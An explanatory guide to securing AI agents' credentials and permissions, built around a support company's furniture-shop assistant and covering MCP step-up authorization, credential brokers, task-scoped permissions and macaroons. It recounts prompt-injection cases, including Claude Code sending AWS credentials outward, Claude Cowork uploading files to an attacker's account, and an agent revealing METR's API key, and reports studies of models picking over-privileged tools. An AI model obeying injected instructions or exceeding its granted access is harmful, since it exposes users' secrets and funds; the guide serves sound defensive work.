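Suppose a customer has logged in on the furniture shop's web chat and asks about an order. The runtime has a token for the records server with the scope "orders:read". She then asks to change her delivery address. The records server rejects the request with a 403 error that identifies the missing scope, "addresses:write", and the runtime requests a new token from the authorization server, a process called step-up authorization.

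Under the specification, the runtime should request its previously requested scopes as well as the ones it now needs, so the new token has both "orders:read" and "addresses:write".

Soormally, in *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, describes what happened with a client that replaced its scopes instead. The client was an official example from MCP's TypeScript software kit. In the shop's case, the same fault would look like this:

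1. The address change requires "addresses:write", so the runtime gets a token with only that scope.
2. The next order lookup fails because the new token lacks "orders:read".
3. The runtime gets a token with only "orders:read".
4. The next address change fails, and the runtime returns to step 1.

In Soormally's test, the browser kept reopening to ask for approval. An earlier version of the specification had tried to avoid such problems by having servers list the scopes a client already held, along with the new one. This required the server to inspect the client's token and mixed up what the operation needed with what the client had done before. Soormally proposed that the server name only the scopes the operation needs and the client keep track of those it already holds. The July revision takes this approach.

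The union fixes the loop, but access tends to grow because the procedure adds scopes and has no step for removing them. Suppose the shop has 200 web chats a day, and customers change their address in 10 of them. If all the chats share one token, every chat after the first address change can also change addresses, as can an attacker who gets instructions into any of those chats.

The company can contain this in several ways:

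- Keep a separate list of scopes for each session, so that every new chat starts with "orders:read". Only 10 of the 200 chats then get the wider token.
- Use the wider token for one action and then discard it. OAuth lets a client request fewer scopes when it uses a refresh token. The refresh token itself still covers both scopes, so the company has to guard it accordingly.
- Put dangerous functions, such as exporting all of a shop's records, on a server of their own. Tokens for ordinary lookups then name a different audience and can't open it.
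- Set a maximum for each channel in the authorization server, which can refuse scopes that a client requests.

During an email session, there may be nobody present to approve a step-up. The specification allows a client acting on its own behalf to give up immediately, so the email runtime can do that and pass the request to a member of staff.

Approving a new scope also doesn't prove who is at the keyboard. Paktiti notes in *MCP*, a post for the identity company WorkOS, that the protocol's step-up does not check whether the user has logged in recently or is still present. The shop requires a one-time code before it sends a refund to a different card, so the runtime has to ask for that code itself. Dissanayaka makes a similar point about the user's original consent, which OAuth records once but the agent may use hundreds of calls later for something the user never pictured.

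### Approving connections through a company's identity provider

If 20 of the furniture shop's staff use the assistant in Slack and each has to approve all four tools, they will have to give 80 approvals. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, a Model Context Protocol extension declared stable in June 2026, replaces these approvals with central rules. The rules are kept in the shop's identity provider, the service staff use to log in to their work accounts.

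Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes the steps. When the trainee wants to make a refund:

1. She logs in through the shop's identity provider, which gives the runtime a signed statement of who she is.
2. The runtime sends this statement back to the identity provider and asks for access to the refund server.
3. The identity provider checks the shop's rules, for example whether her group may use refunds. If so, it issues a short-lived grant that names the company's authorization server as its audience.
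4. The runtime presents the grant to the authorization server, which checks it and issues an access token for the refund server.

She sees no approval page. When someone joins or leaves, the shop's administrator changes their access in one place, where there is also a record of every decision. The extension also makes it harder for an employee to connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

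Okta was the first identity provider to support it. Anthropic's Claude applications and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code support it as clients, and Asana, Atlassian, Figma and several other companies support it on their servers. The identity provider, client and server must all support it for a connection to use it, so the shop may still need ordinary approvals for some tools. It also covers only people who log in through the identity provider. The customer with the broken lamp doesn't, so her refund still relies on the manager's approval.

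Central approval puts both information and control in one place. An administrator who puts the trainee in the wrong group gives her access to every tool that group can use. An attacker who takes over the administrator's account could do the same for all 20 staff. If the identity provider fails, nobody can get a new grant. WorkOS adds that many servers used the approval page to let users choose which account or workspace to connect. Without that page, servers have to determine this from the claims in the grant, and a mistake could connect the wrong one.

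Parecki and colleagues' draft, on which the extension is based, lets the authorization server narrow or refuse what the identity provider approved, so the company can keep its £100 limit even if a shop's rules are too generous. The draft also recommends this method only for clients that have their own credential. Someone who steals the trainee's signed statement would then need the runtime's credential too.

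The support company's 50 tenants may use 50 different identity providers, so its authorization server should accept each provider's grants only for that provider's own tenant. An authorization server may match people to existing accounts by email address if it doesn't recognise their permanent identifier. If it did so without checking which provider had issued the grant, tenant 23's administrator could create a user with the email address of the furniture shop's manager and get into her account. This would resemble the weak account linking in BodySnatcher.

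Revoking an employee's access immediately stops only new grants, although the extension's documentation states that revocation takes effect immediately. In the draft's examples, a grant lasts 1,000 seconds and an access token lasts 24 hours. Someone who got a grant just before losing access could exchange it about 17 minutes later for a token that works for another 24 hours. With the company's ten-minute tokens, that access would end within 27 minutes.

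## Keep secret values away from the model

Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use a stolen secret. The company can also keep secrets such as payment keys out of the model's context, the text the model reads before each reply, so that an attacker can't trick the model into revealing them.

### Where a pasted key ends up

Suppose the furniture shop's manager pastes the shop's payment key into Slack and asks the assistant why refunds are failing. By the end of the conversation, there could be copies of the key in five more places:

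| Place | How the key gets there |
|---|---|
| Conversation history | The runtime saves her message and sends it to the model again on every turn |
| Logs | The runtime records the full text of each request to the model |
| Memory | The model saves notes for later sessions and includes the key |
| Generated code | The model writes a test script with the key in it |
| Error messages | The payment service rejects the test, and its error message repeats the request, key included |

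*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same spread. The copying happens before any attack. An attacker who gets instructions into a later session may find the key in the assistant's memory, long after the manager has forgotten about it.

A key in a settings file spreads in the same way once an agent reads the file or runs a program that prints the key. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* found that printed secrets and similar output made up 73.5% of the problems that careless developers introduced. Developers often print values while testing and forget to remove the command. Agent frameworks add a program's output to the model's context, so a forgotten command can expose a key to anyone who can write to the model. One add-on for Google Workspace printed an access token and a refresh token.

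Coding agents also leave copies of secrets on disk. According to SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026), the sign-in files of OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code may contain access and refresh tokens. *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Claude Code also saves the contents of files it reads, including files of secrets, as plain text in its session records. Backup and cloud-sync programs can then copy those records elsewhere.

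If the manager deletes her Slack message, all these copies remain. Some systems keep them on purpose. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service with a session log that programs can add to but not rewrite, so that an agent can recover messages that have dropped out of its context. Composio keeps the full contents of tool requests and replies for up to a year by default, and O'Leary explains that switching this off doesn't delete what Composio has already stored. Published code is even harder to clean up. After developers removed hard-coded keys from 107 repositories, the skills study still found the same keys in more than 50 independent copies.

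The manager should therefore revoke the key first, which makes every copy useless, and clean up afterwards. A search for the exact key can miss copies, because programs often store text in an altered form. *scan-for-secrets 0.1* (Willison, 2026) describes a tool that also looks for common encodings of each secret.

The company can also give her a safer way to enter a key. In OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy*, the agent can request a secret by name, and the user types the value into a masked box that sends it straight to the secret store, so it never enters the chat. Kenney and colleagues recommend blocking messages that appear to contain keys and offering a link to a similar form instead.

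### Why the model can't guard a secret

Giving a model keys and telling it never to reveal them is risky, because tests of this kind of trust have gone badly. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step told Claude Code to read the computer's AWS credentials and send them to an outside address, and it did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, the model's defences against injected text had nothing unusual to detect.

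*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on simulated phishing pages, using invented account details. All seven submitted details to a phishing page in some runs, even when their only job was to sort an inbox. They leaked less when sorting an inbox than when a user told them to log in, but they also left more genuine tasks undone. In the login runs, most models leaked less and completed more genuine tasks when they were given a list of trusted addresses and told to check it.

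In another test, the phishing email concerned a real task, such as an unpaid bill, and the model had to ignore the link and use the genuine site. The best model did this in 27.7% of cases and the worst in none. The strongest current models were not among the seven tested and might do better. But the support assistant always sends refunds to the same payment service, so the model doesn't need to choose where a key goes.

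A model that can run code can read a key stored in an environment variable. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that many agent frameworks still guide developers to store keys this way, unencrypted. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can read any secret in its environment, even one that came from a secure store. It recommends a credential broker, a trusted service that attaches credentials to outgoing requests so the model never sees them.

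### How a broker handles the lamp refund

So far the refund server has held the payment keys of all 50 tenants. If the company moves these keys to a broker, the £40 refund works like this:

1. The model asks for a refund of £40 on order 4471 and names the connection "refunds". It doesn't supply a key or a web address.
2. The runtime adds the tenant and session, which it has already verified, and sends the request to the refund server with a ten-minute token.
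3. The refund server checks that the order belongs to the furniture shop and that the amount is within the £100 limit. It then exchanges its token for one meant for the broker.
4. The broker takes the tenant from the new token and looks up the rules for the shop's "refunds" connection. They allow one type of request to one address at the payment service.
5. If the request fits the rules, the broker decrypts the shop's payment key, attaches it and sends the request.
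6. The broker removes any credentials from the reply and returns only the fields the refund server needs, such as the refund's number and status.
7. The runtime tells the model that the refund went through.

Only the broker and the payment service handle the key. The model can still request a refund, but it can't copy the key into an email for someone else to use.

The checks in steps 4 and 5 need to cover more than the destination. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a broker that checks a request's type, host and path, and then its size and headers. It also checks that the body has the expected format. If any check fails, the broker refuses the request without using the secret.

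Their broker also rejects requests that already contain a credential. Anthropic learned why this matters from an outside report about Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. A malicious file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy that filtered outgoing traffic allowed the upload because Anthropic's own API was an approved destination. Anthropic's new proxy accepts only the token issued for the current session.

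An approved destination could also redirect a request to another site. OpenClaw's proxy doesn't follow redirects. It checks each redirected request as a new one, so the key can't go to an address the operator hasn't approved.

A service's reply needs cleaning before it reaches the model, because some services repeat what they receive. In an example from OpenAI's *Shell*, a model calls a test site that returns the headers of every request, then reports what came back. The model uses a placeholder, which a separate program replaces with the real key when the request is sent. OpenAI promises that the real key won't appear in the model's context, so something has to remove it from the site's reply. OpenClaw warns that its own proxy does not stop an approved site from sending a credential back. Returning only a few expected fields is safer than searching the reply for the key, because a search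 could miss an encoded copy.

Placeholders are useful for software that won't start without a key. Docker's *Credentials* describes a proxy outside the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent runs. Programs inside the sandbox find a dummy value where they expect the key, and the proxy replaces it with the real key in requests to the right service.

A broker doesn't have to slow the assistant noticeably. Jin and colleagues found that theirs added 0.15 milliseconds to each web request on a local test system. They also prompted agents to reveal an API key. The two systems that gave the key to the agent leaked it in every trial, while the broker never leaked it. None of the three systems made a request outside its permitted scope, so the test couldn't show whether the broker would have stopped one.

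### Corvic's test of its own vault

Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic AI, which sells a broker called Corvic Security Vault. On 27 September 2026 they ran two experiments on it, one with a connection to GitHub and the other with a connection to FRED, a database of economic statistics. They sent a fixed set of probes from inside the sandbox where an agent's code runs, having decided in advance what each result should be. All 16 security probes gave the expected result. The main ones were:

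| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Call GitHub from code that has no key | The call succeeded, so the vault had added the key |
| Search 20 environment variables and 12 common file locations | No credentials found |
| Call three sites that repeat the request they receive | No credentials in the replies |
| Call OpenAI's API while connected to GitHub | OpenAI refused the call because it had no credential |
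| Ask the cloud provider's internal service for the machine's own credentials | No answer |

The successful GitHub call is a positive control. Without it, a sandbox with no working network connection could have produced the same clean results as a secure vault. The calls to the three repeating sites and to OpenAI are negative controls, which check that the vault doesn't attach the key to requests to other destinations.

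The FRED connection failed because the vault sent the key in a header, but FRED requires it in the web address and returned a missing-key error. The key didn't leak, and the researchers scored this as a functional fault, separately from the 16 probes. The positive control therefore worked for only one of the two connections. After such a failure, an engineer might be tempted to paste the key into the agent's code, so the support company should test each connection before it goes live. If a service requires the key in the web address, the broker must remove the key from its own logs, since programs routinely record full addresses.

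Kenney and colleagues are open about how little 16 probes can establish. They did not test:

- chains of redirects, or DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes the machine that an approved name points to
- theft of a token while the vault is refreshing it
- MCP sessions or tools that control a web browser
- an approved service that an attacker has taken over
- many requests at once

The experiments also did not verify how the vault encrypts and stores credentials, whether it keeps tenants apart, or whether its logs are complete. The support company would need to know all of this before trusting a vault with the keys of 50 businesses. The experiments are decent evidence that ordinary code in Corvic's sandbox can't find the GitHub key, but they don't show how well the vault resists a determined attacker.

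### The METR theft

On 31 August, METR (2026) published an account of the theft of its model-provider key. In March, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal machine rented from AWS. The web application that controlled the agents was supposed to require a Google login, but AI had written its code, and a fault silently turned the login off. The application was open to the internet for several days.

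METR suspects that the attacker found the machine by searching lists of newly registered websites for words related to AI agents. The attacker prompted an agent to reveal its API key, then added their own login key so that they could return to the machine. They used the stolen API key for three weeks, spending about $600,000 worth of credits that the model developer had given METR for free. METR found no sign that the attacker had reached sensitive data.

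Several things hid the theft. METR's evaluations use huge amounts of model output and often produce odd errors, so heavy use didn't look suspicious. Not all users of its dashboard could see the requests that the provider had refused for exceeding its rate limit. There was no bill to alarm anyone, and at the time METR could not set a spending limit on that kind of key.

A broker, a spending limit and better monitoring would each have helped in a different way:

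| Measure | What it would have changed | What the attacker could still have done |
|---|---|---|
| Broker on a separate machine | The agent would have had no provider key to reveal | Send requests through the broker while in control of the agent's machine |
| Spending limit | The provider would have refused requests above the limit | Spend up to the limit |
| Monitoring | METR could have revoked the key sooner | Spend freely until someone responded to the alert |

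The broker has to be on a separate machine because the attacker could log in to this one. The attacker would then have been able to use the key only through a machine that METR could shut down, whereas the stolen key worked from anywhere. The broker could also have enforced a limit that the provider didn't offer. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a credential proxy for a healthcare company that limits how often an agent can make requests, how large they are and where they go.

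The theft averaged about $29,000 a day. If the spending was spread evenly, a limit of $5,000 a day would have kept the total to $105,000, and an alert that led METR to revoke the key after two days would have kept it to about $57,000. METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where possible and set up monitoring for unusual use.

Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, reports that another thief spent money faster, running up about $82,000 in two days with a key stolen from a team of three developers in Mexico. The team normally paid about $180 a month for AI services, so a monthly limit of $1,000 would have left plenty of room for normal growth. The support company's number of conversations is fairly steady, so it can also set a tight limit on its model API key. It can have the broker count requests for each tenant, so that an attack through one shop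 doesn't use up the budget for the other 49.

### What a broker can't stop

A broker keeps a credential's value secret, but an attacker may not need the value if he can get the assistant to use the credential for him. Suppose he buys a £90 chair from the furniture shop, then sends the assistant an email with hidden instructions to refund it. The order is real, the amount is within the limit and the request goes to the payment service, so the broker attaches the key. Anthropic notes that the log of such an attack shows only a successful, authorised call.

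Like encryption, a broker doesn't narrow a key's scope. If the company put its old customer-records key behind the broker, a mistake in the broker's rules could let one shop's session read another's records. Kenney and colleagues scored several threats before and after adding a vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many privileges fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are their own judgements of a product their employer sells, though the small second reduction does little to promote it.

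Some designs hide a key but leave its use almost unrestricted. Docker can let programs in a sandbox request signatures made with a login key on the user's computer. The programs can't copy the key, but an attacker who injects an instruction could use it to log in to any server that accepts it and that the sandbox's network rules allow. Jin and colleagues avoid this by having the broker log in itself and run only commands that match an approved pattern.

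The agent also needs a credential to use the broker, and an attacker may be able to steal it. In the setup OpenAI describes, code in the sandbox can read a key, but that key only lets the sandbox connect to OpenAI's service. Anthropic's managed agents reach their tools through a proxy that accepts a token tied to one session. The support company can do the same with its ten-minute tokens. A thief who copied one could ask the broker for refunds at the furniture shop until the token expired, but would never have the payment key.

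The broker becomes the most attractive target in the system because it can decrypt every credential. Composio, which runs such a broker, has been breached. Jin and colleagues assume that an attacker doesn't have full control of the broker's machine, because one with full control could read secrets from its memory. New code is a particular risk. In the Claude Cowork case, the virtual machine around the agent worked correctly, but a proxy Anthropic had written itself failed. Anthropic advises using well-tested components wherever possible.

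Splitting the broker's work between two programs can reduce the damage from a break-in. The draft proposal *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) separates the program that decides whether to allow a request from the one that delivers the credential. An attacker who takes over the first program could approve bad requests, but couldn't read the stored keys if only the second can decrypt them.

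### One shared broker or one for each tenant

The support company can run one broker for everyone or a separate one for each business:

| | One shared broker | One for each tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of tenant, channel and tool that a break-in exposes | 600 | 12 |
| If the broker fails to check the tenant | One shop's session can use another's key | The broker has no other tenant's key to use |
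| If the broker stops working | Tools fail for all 50 tenants | Tools fail for one tenant |
| Brokers to run and update | 1 | 50 |

A shared broker must check the tenant correctly every time. According to O'Leary, Composio ties each stored account to one project, includes the project in every database query, and runs each tool call in its own temporary container. The customer's application supplies the user's identity when it opens a session, so nothing the model writes can select another user's token. These measures are sensible, but this is a vendor's description of its own service, and neither Jin and colleagues nor Kenney and colleagues tested whether their brokers keep tenants apart.

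Some brokers aren't designed to be shared in this way. OpenClaw has one secret store for everyone who uses a gateway and can't assign a secret to a particular person, so the company would need a separate gateway for each tenant. In Docker's system, an operator can make a secret available to all sandboxes or to just one. The company should use the single-sandbox option for tenants' credentials, even though it takes more work.

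The company can get most of the benefit of separate brokers by running the same broker software as 50 processes, each with its own workload certificate. The key service gives each process only its own tenant's keys. Engineers maintain one program, although they must still keep 50 copies running. As with the runtimes, an attacker who controls a whole machine gets the credentials of every tenant on it, so it may be worth giving a tenant whose account can move large sums its own machine.

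## Narrow permissions to the task and to each sub-agent

A broker hides the furniture shop's payment key, but it still attaches the key to any refund its rules allow. The company can tighten those rules by giving each conversation only the permissions its task requires. If the assistant hands part of a task to another agent, that agent should get even fewer permissions.

### Why a role's permissions are too broad for one task

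A human support agent at the shop might tell one customer when his table will arrive and then refund another for a broken lamp. Changing her permissions between those tasks would take longer than doing them, so her login lets her do everything the job might involve.

The assistant doesn't need this compromise. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, points out that an agent's tasks arrive as text, so software can choose the permissions for each one in milliseconds. Suppose the assistant's role on the email channel includes five permissions:

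| Permission | Answer a question about a delivery | Refund the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Needed | Needed |
| Read earlier tickets | Not needed | Not needed |
| Open a ticket | Not needed | Needed |
| Create a refund | Not needed | Needed |
| Send a new email | Not needed | Needed |

Suppose also that 200 customers email the shop each day and 180 of them only ask questions. If every session has the role's permissions, hidden instructions in any of the 200 emails could lead to a refund. If sessions for questions can only read an order, an attacker has to write an email that passes for a refund request.

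### Four ways to choose the permissions

The company can choose the smaller set of permissions in advance, work it out from the request, check each call as it happens, or ask a person:

| Method | At the furniture shop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed profile | A "question" session can read one order, and a "refund" session has three more permissions | Someone has to foresee every kind of task |
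| Derivation from the request | Software reads the email and predicts which permissions the task requires | The customer, who may be an attacker, writes the email |
| Per-call policy | The refund server checks the order and the amount before it pays | Someone has to write rules for every tool |
| Human approval | A member of staff approves the refund | It is slow, and people stop reading what they approve |

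Fixed profiles are the easiest to review because staff can read the whole list, but the runtime still has to pick the right one. In web chat, a customer can indicate which profile is needed by pressing a button marked "refund". An email session can start with the "question" profile and change to "refund" only if the conversation requires it.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent whose permissions depend on the request. The host program limits those permissions for the whole task before the model reads any project files or tool output, so malicious text in those files can't raise the limit. This suits requests from people the company trusts, such as the shop's manager writing in Slack.

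A per-call policy can check details that a general permission doesn't specify, such as which order a refund is for and how much it is. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited three popular agent frameworks: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. By default, all three control which tools a model can call, but such frameworks don't separately authorise each call. The company therefore has to add that check itself, and the refund server is a good place for it.

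*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that ask for human approval before every call, only before risky ones, once at the start, or never. Frequent requests may not protect anyone. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests, though most of those may have been reasonable.

Zhu and colleagues' MiniScope system prompts the user to approve a group of similar calls instead of each call. The user can allow the group once, for the session or permanently. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

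The shop can combine these methods. Each session starts with a fixed profile, the refund server checks every refund, and a staff member approves any refund over £100.

### Noyan's test of task-based permissions

Noyan measured how much access an organisation could withhold by choosing permissions for each task. The test used 600 office tasks that a language model had written for six departments of an invented company. Each task's label listed which of 15 permissions it required. Noyan trained a small language model, RoBERTa-large, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

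This classifier estimates how likely the task is to require each permission. The system grants a permission only if the estimate is above a threshold, which is higher for riskier permissions. Separately, a role limit excludes anything that the employee's department never uses.

To measure the access that remains, Noyan gives each permission a risk score. The four most dangerous score 3 points each, the next eight score 2 and the last three score 1:

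```
(4 × 3) + (8 × 2) + (3 × 1) = 31 points
```

An agent with all 15 permissions has 31 points of access on every task. The results were:

| Method | Average points left | Share removed | Tasks that lost a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant everything | 31.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Role limits | 22.35 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Task classifier | 4.89 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 4.85 | 84.4% | 23% |

The difference between 27.9% and 84.4% is large, but the share removed includes permissions the task required, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Adding role limits to the classifier raised the score by 0.2 percentage points, entirely by removing a necessary permission from two tasks.

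The classifier's score was close to the best possible. Of the 4.89 points it left on average, only 0.53 were unnecessary. The tasks required at least the other 4.36, so even a perfect classifier could have removed no more than about 86%.

The harder problem is that 21% of tasks lost a permission they needed. Before the experiments, Noyan had set targets of less than 10% for this rate and at least 0.90 for precision, and no setting met both. With only 100 test tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%, all above the target. At the furniture shop, a rate of 21% would stall 42 of the 200 daily emails until the runtime granted more access or a staff member stepped in. The shop's emails are less varied than the work of six departments, so its rate might be lower.

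A larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had the opposite tradeoff. At one shared setting, it withheld a necessary permission in 11% of tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 42%. The rates for RoBERTa-large were 21% and 23%, respectively.

Noyan argues that better permissions would help more than a better classifier. A single broad permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the excess risk at the recommended setting. No classifier can separate a harmless lookup from a dangerous one if the same permission covers both. The support company can avoid this by defining a permission to read one order instead of a permission to read customer records.

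### When an attacker writes the request

All of Noyan's test tasks were legitimate, so the study doesn't show how the classifier performs under attack. Noyan warns that the classifier will grant too much access if an attacker manipulates the task description.

This matters more for customer support than for office work. In Noyan's setting, an employee describes the task and an attacker has to find a way to interfere. At the furniture shop, the attacker can write the request himself. If he emails "please refund my chair", even a perfect classifier will give his session permission to create a refund, because the task requires it, even though the email doesn't establish whether he is entitled to one.

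Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose hiding a risky tool from the model until a trusted program has confirmed certain facts. For a refund, the steps might be:

1. The session starts with a tool for reading orders. The refund tool is absent, so the model can't call it.
2. The records server confirms that the sender's address matches the order.
3. The records server also confirms that the customer paid and has not already had a refund.
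4. The runtime adds the refund tool, limited to that order.

The email cannot set these facts, even if it contains the words "order confirmed". In tests that included seven hosted models, this method stopped injected instructions from triggering the hidden tools, and the models could still complete tasks that legitimately needed those tools. When Iyer and Babu let injected text forge the confirmations, the protection failed.

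Their method also prefers plans that avoid risky tools. It scores a plan by adding its number of steps to a penalty:

```
score = steps + λ × risk points
```

A read-only tool has 0 risk points, a reversible change has 1, and an irreversible or outwardly visible action has 4. The method picks the plan with the lowest score. With λ at its default of 2, one irreversible action adds 8 to the score, so the method picks a safe plan even if it is up to seven steps longer.

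Iyer and Babu don't claim to prevent misuse of a tool after the system has properly made it available. An attacker who actually bought a £90 chair would pass all the checks above, and could then ask for a refund while keeping the chair. To prevent that, the shop needs an ordinary business rule, such as waiting until the chair is returned before issuing the refund.

### How often agents take more access than they need

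MiniScope starts from the calls an agent plans to make and finds the smallest set of OAuth scopes that permits them. This is harder than it sounds. Suppose the assistant needs to look up one order and its delivery, and the records server offers three scopes:

| Scope | Calls it permits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| orders:read | Get an order, list all orders | 2 |
| deliveries:read | Get a delivery, list all deliveries | 2 |
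| order-status | Get an order, get a delivery, get an invoice | 3 |

The cost is the number of calls a scope permits. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call gives the first two, for a total of 4. But "order-status" covers both calls at a cost of 3. MiniScope treats this as an optimisation problem:

```
minimise    the sum of cost(v) × x(v) over all scopes v
subject to  at least one chosen scope permits each planned call
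```

Here x(v) is 1 if the solver selects the scope and 0 if it doesn't. There is often more than one scope to choose from. Zhu and colleagues found that more than one scope could authorise 24 of Google Calendar's 37 calls.

Counting calls is a rough way to measure power, since listing every customer's orders counts the same as getting one invoice. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best set of scopes is unique. Two sets could tie on call count but give access to quite different data.

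Zhu and colleagues also gave language models the same job, using synthetic requests for ten real applications. The proprietary models of 2025 chose an optimal set in 70–83% of cases and the open models in 20–34%. Newer models may do better, but *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites another study in which leading models left out permissions a task required and granted ones it didn't use.

The connection itself can also have more access than it needs. Zhu and colleagues examined nine connections that ChatGPT and Claude offered to services such as Gmail, and found that six requested more access than they used. ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested scopes that permitted 50 kinds of call when 32 would have been enough. The providers may have changed these settings since December 2025.

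Even with suitable permissions, a model may choose a more powerful tool than it needs. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could do the job. Six models used a more powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in more than 30% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%.

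This got worse when the first call to an ordinary tool failed for a temporary reason, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but turned to one in 13 more after trying a single ordinary tool, and in another 35 after trying two.

Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. It reduced the rate for one small model from 68.8% to 62.5% but raised it for another from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training models specifically to choose weaker tools worked better, cutting the rate for Qwen3-8B from 64.9% to 27.0%.

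Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tried a cheaper remedy on the same scenarios. They added a note to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". For the model Qwen3.5-397B, the results were:

| Information given to the model | Used a powerful tool too early | Finished without a powerful tool |
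|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 18.8% |
| Note on each tool | 19.1% | 21.5% |
| Instruction to use the least privilege | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 51.1% |

The notes halved early use of powerful tools, but mostly by delaying it. The model tried each of the three ordinary tools once, got a temporary error each time, and then used a powerful one, although any of the ordinary tools would have worked on a second attempt. The support company can remove much of the reason for this switch by having the runtime retry temporary errors. It should also keep powerful tools out of sessions that don't require them, since neither notes nor instructions prevent a model from calling one.

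Add-ons can also cause an agent to exceed its task. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 68,312 published skills. One records the user's working sessions, and a user might ask it for a graph of the past week. The skill also includes instructions for the agent to send the report, details of the computer and its command history to someone on Telegram.

Wu and colleagues call an action over-privileged if the user's request doesn't authorise it or the task doesn't require it. To test the second condition, they remove the action, run the task again and have a language model judge whether the result still meets the request. They found over-privileged actions in 6,590 skills, or 9.6%. In a smaller test, they rewrote the skills so that such actions ran only when the task called for them. This cut the cases in which a task triggered an over-privileged action from 472 to 54, and every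 legitimate task still worked.

The percentages in these four studies measure different things:

| Study | What it measured | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noyan | Access withheld before a task starts | 100 synthetic office tasks | 84.4% of risk points removed |
| Zhu and colleagues | Whether a model can find the smallest set of scopes | Synthetic requests for ten real applications | 70–83% optimal for proprietary models |
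| Wu and colleagues | Whether an add-on does more than the user asked | 68,312 published skills | 9.6% did |
| Yang and colleagues | Whether a model picks a stronger tool than it needs | 544 simulated scenarios | Six of eleven models did in over 30% |

An agent could do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, it might always choose the weakest tool available but still hold a connection that permits 18 unnecessary kinds of call.

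### Making weaker tokens for sub-agents

A coordinator is an agent that divides a task among other agents, called sub-agents. Each sub-agent usually has its own context and tools. In *Authority Is Not a String*, the coordinator chooses what to delegate and proposes the permissions, but the sub-agent's authority must come from the limit already set for the whole task.

A sub-agent should have only permissions that its coordinator also has, and usually far fewer of them. One way to do this is attenuation, which means making a weaker token from a stronger one so that nobody can turn the weaker token back into the stronger one. Parkinson and colleagues suggest such credentials for chains of agents and cite macaroons, a token format that Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014.

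A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions and a final code. The issuer computes the first code from the identifier with a secret key K, and anyone who adds a restriction uses the previous code as the key for the next:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, first restriction)
s2 = HMAC(s1, second restriction)
```

HMAC is the same one-way function that the company uses to derive its keys. Suppose the shop's manager asks for a report on recent complaints at 14:00. The coordinator wants a sub-agent to summarise ticket 883, so it should be able to read that one ticket for five minutes:

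1. The ticket server creates a macaroon for the coordinator's session. Its identifier is "tenant 17, tickets, session 8812" and its code is s0.
2. The runtime adds three restrictions on the coordinator's behalf:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "tenant 17, tickets, session 8812")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "ticket 883 only")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "read only")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "expires 14:05")
```

3. The runtime gives the sub-agent the identifier, the text of the three restrictions, and s3. It does not pass on s0, s1 or s2.
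4. The sub-agent sends all of this to the ticket server with its request.
5. The ticket server, which knows K, repeats the four calculations. If its result matches s3, it checks that the request is to read ticket 883 and that the time is before 14:05.

The sub-agent can add restrictions, because it has s3 and can use it as the key for another step. It can't remove any:

| What the sub-agent tries | What happens |
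|---|---|
| Delete the expiry time | The server's calculation ends at s2, which doesn't match s3 |
| Change 14:05 to 15:05 | The server's result no longer matches s3 |
| Add "expires 15:05" to the end | The code is valid, but the server still enforces 14:05 |
| Work out s2 from s3 | The sub-agent would have to reverse HMAC, for which nobody knows a practical method |

Anyone who has s0 can ignore all the later restrictions, so the runtime should do the calculations and keep s0 out of the coordinator's context. Otherwise an attacker could trick the coordinator into revealing a token that covers every ticket the shop has. Each tool server also needs its own key K, because any server that can check a macaroon can create one.

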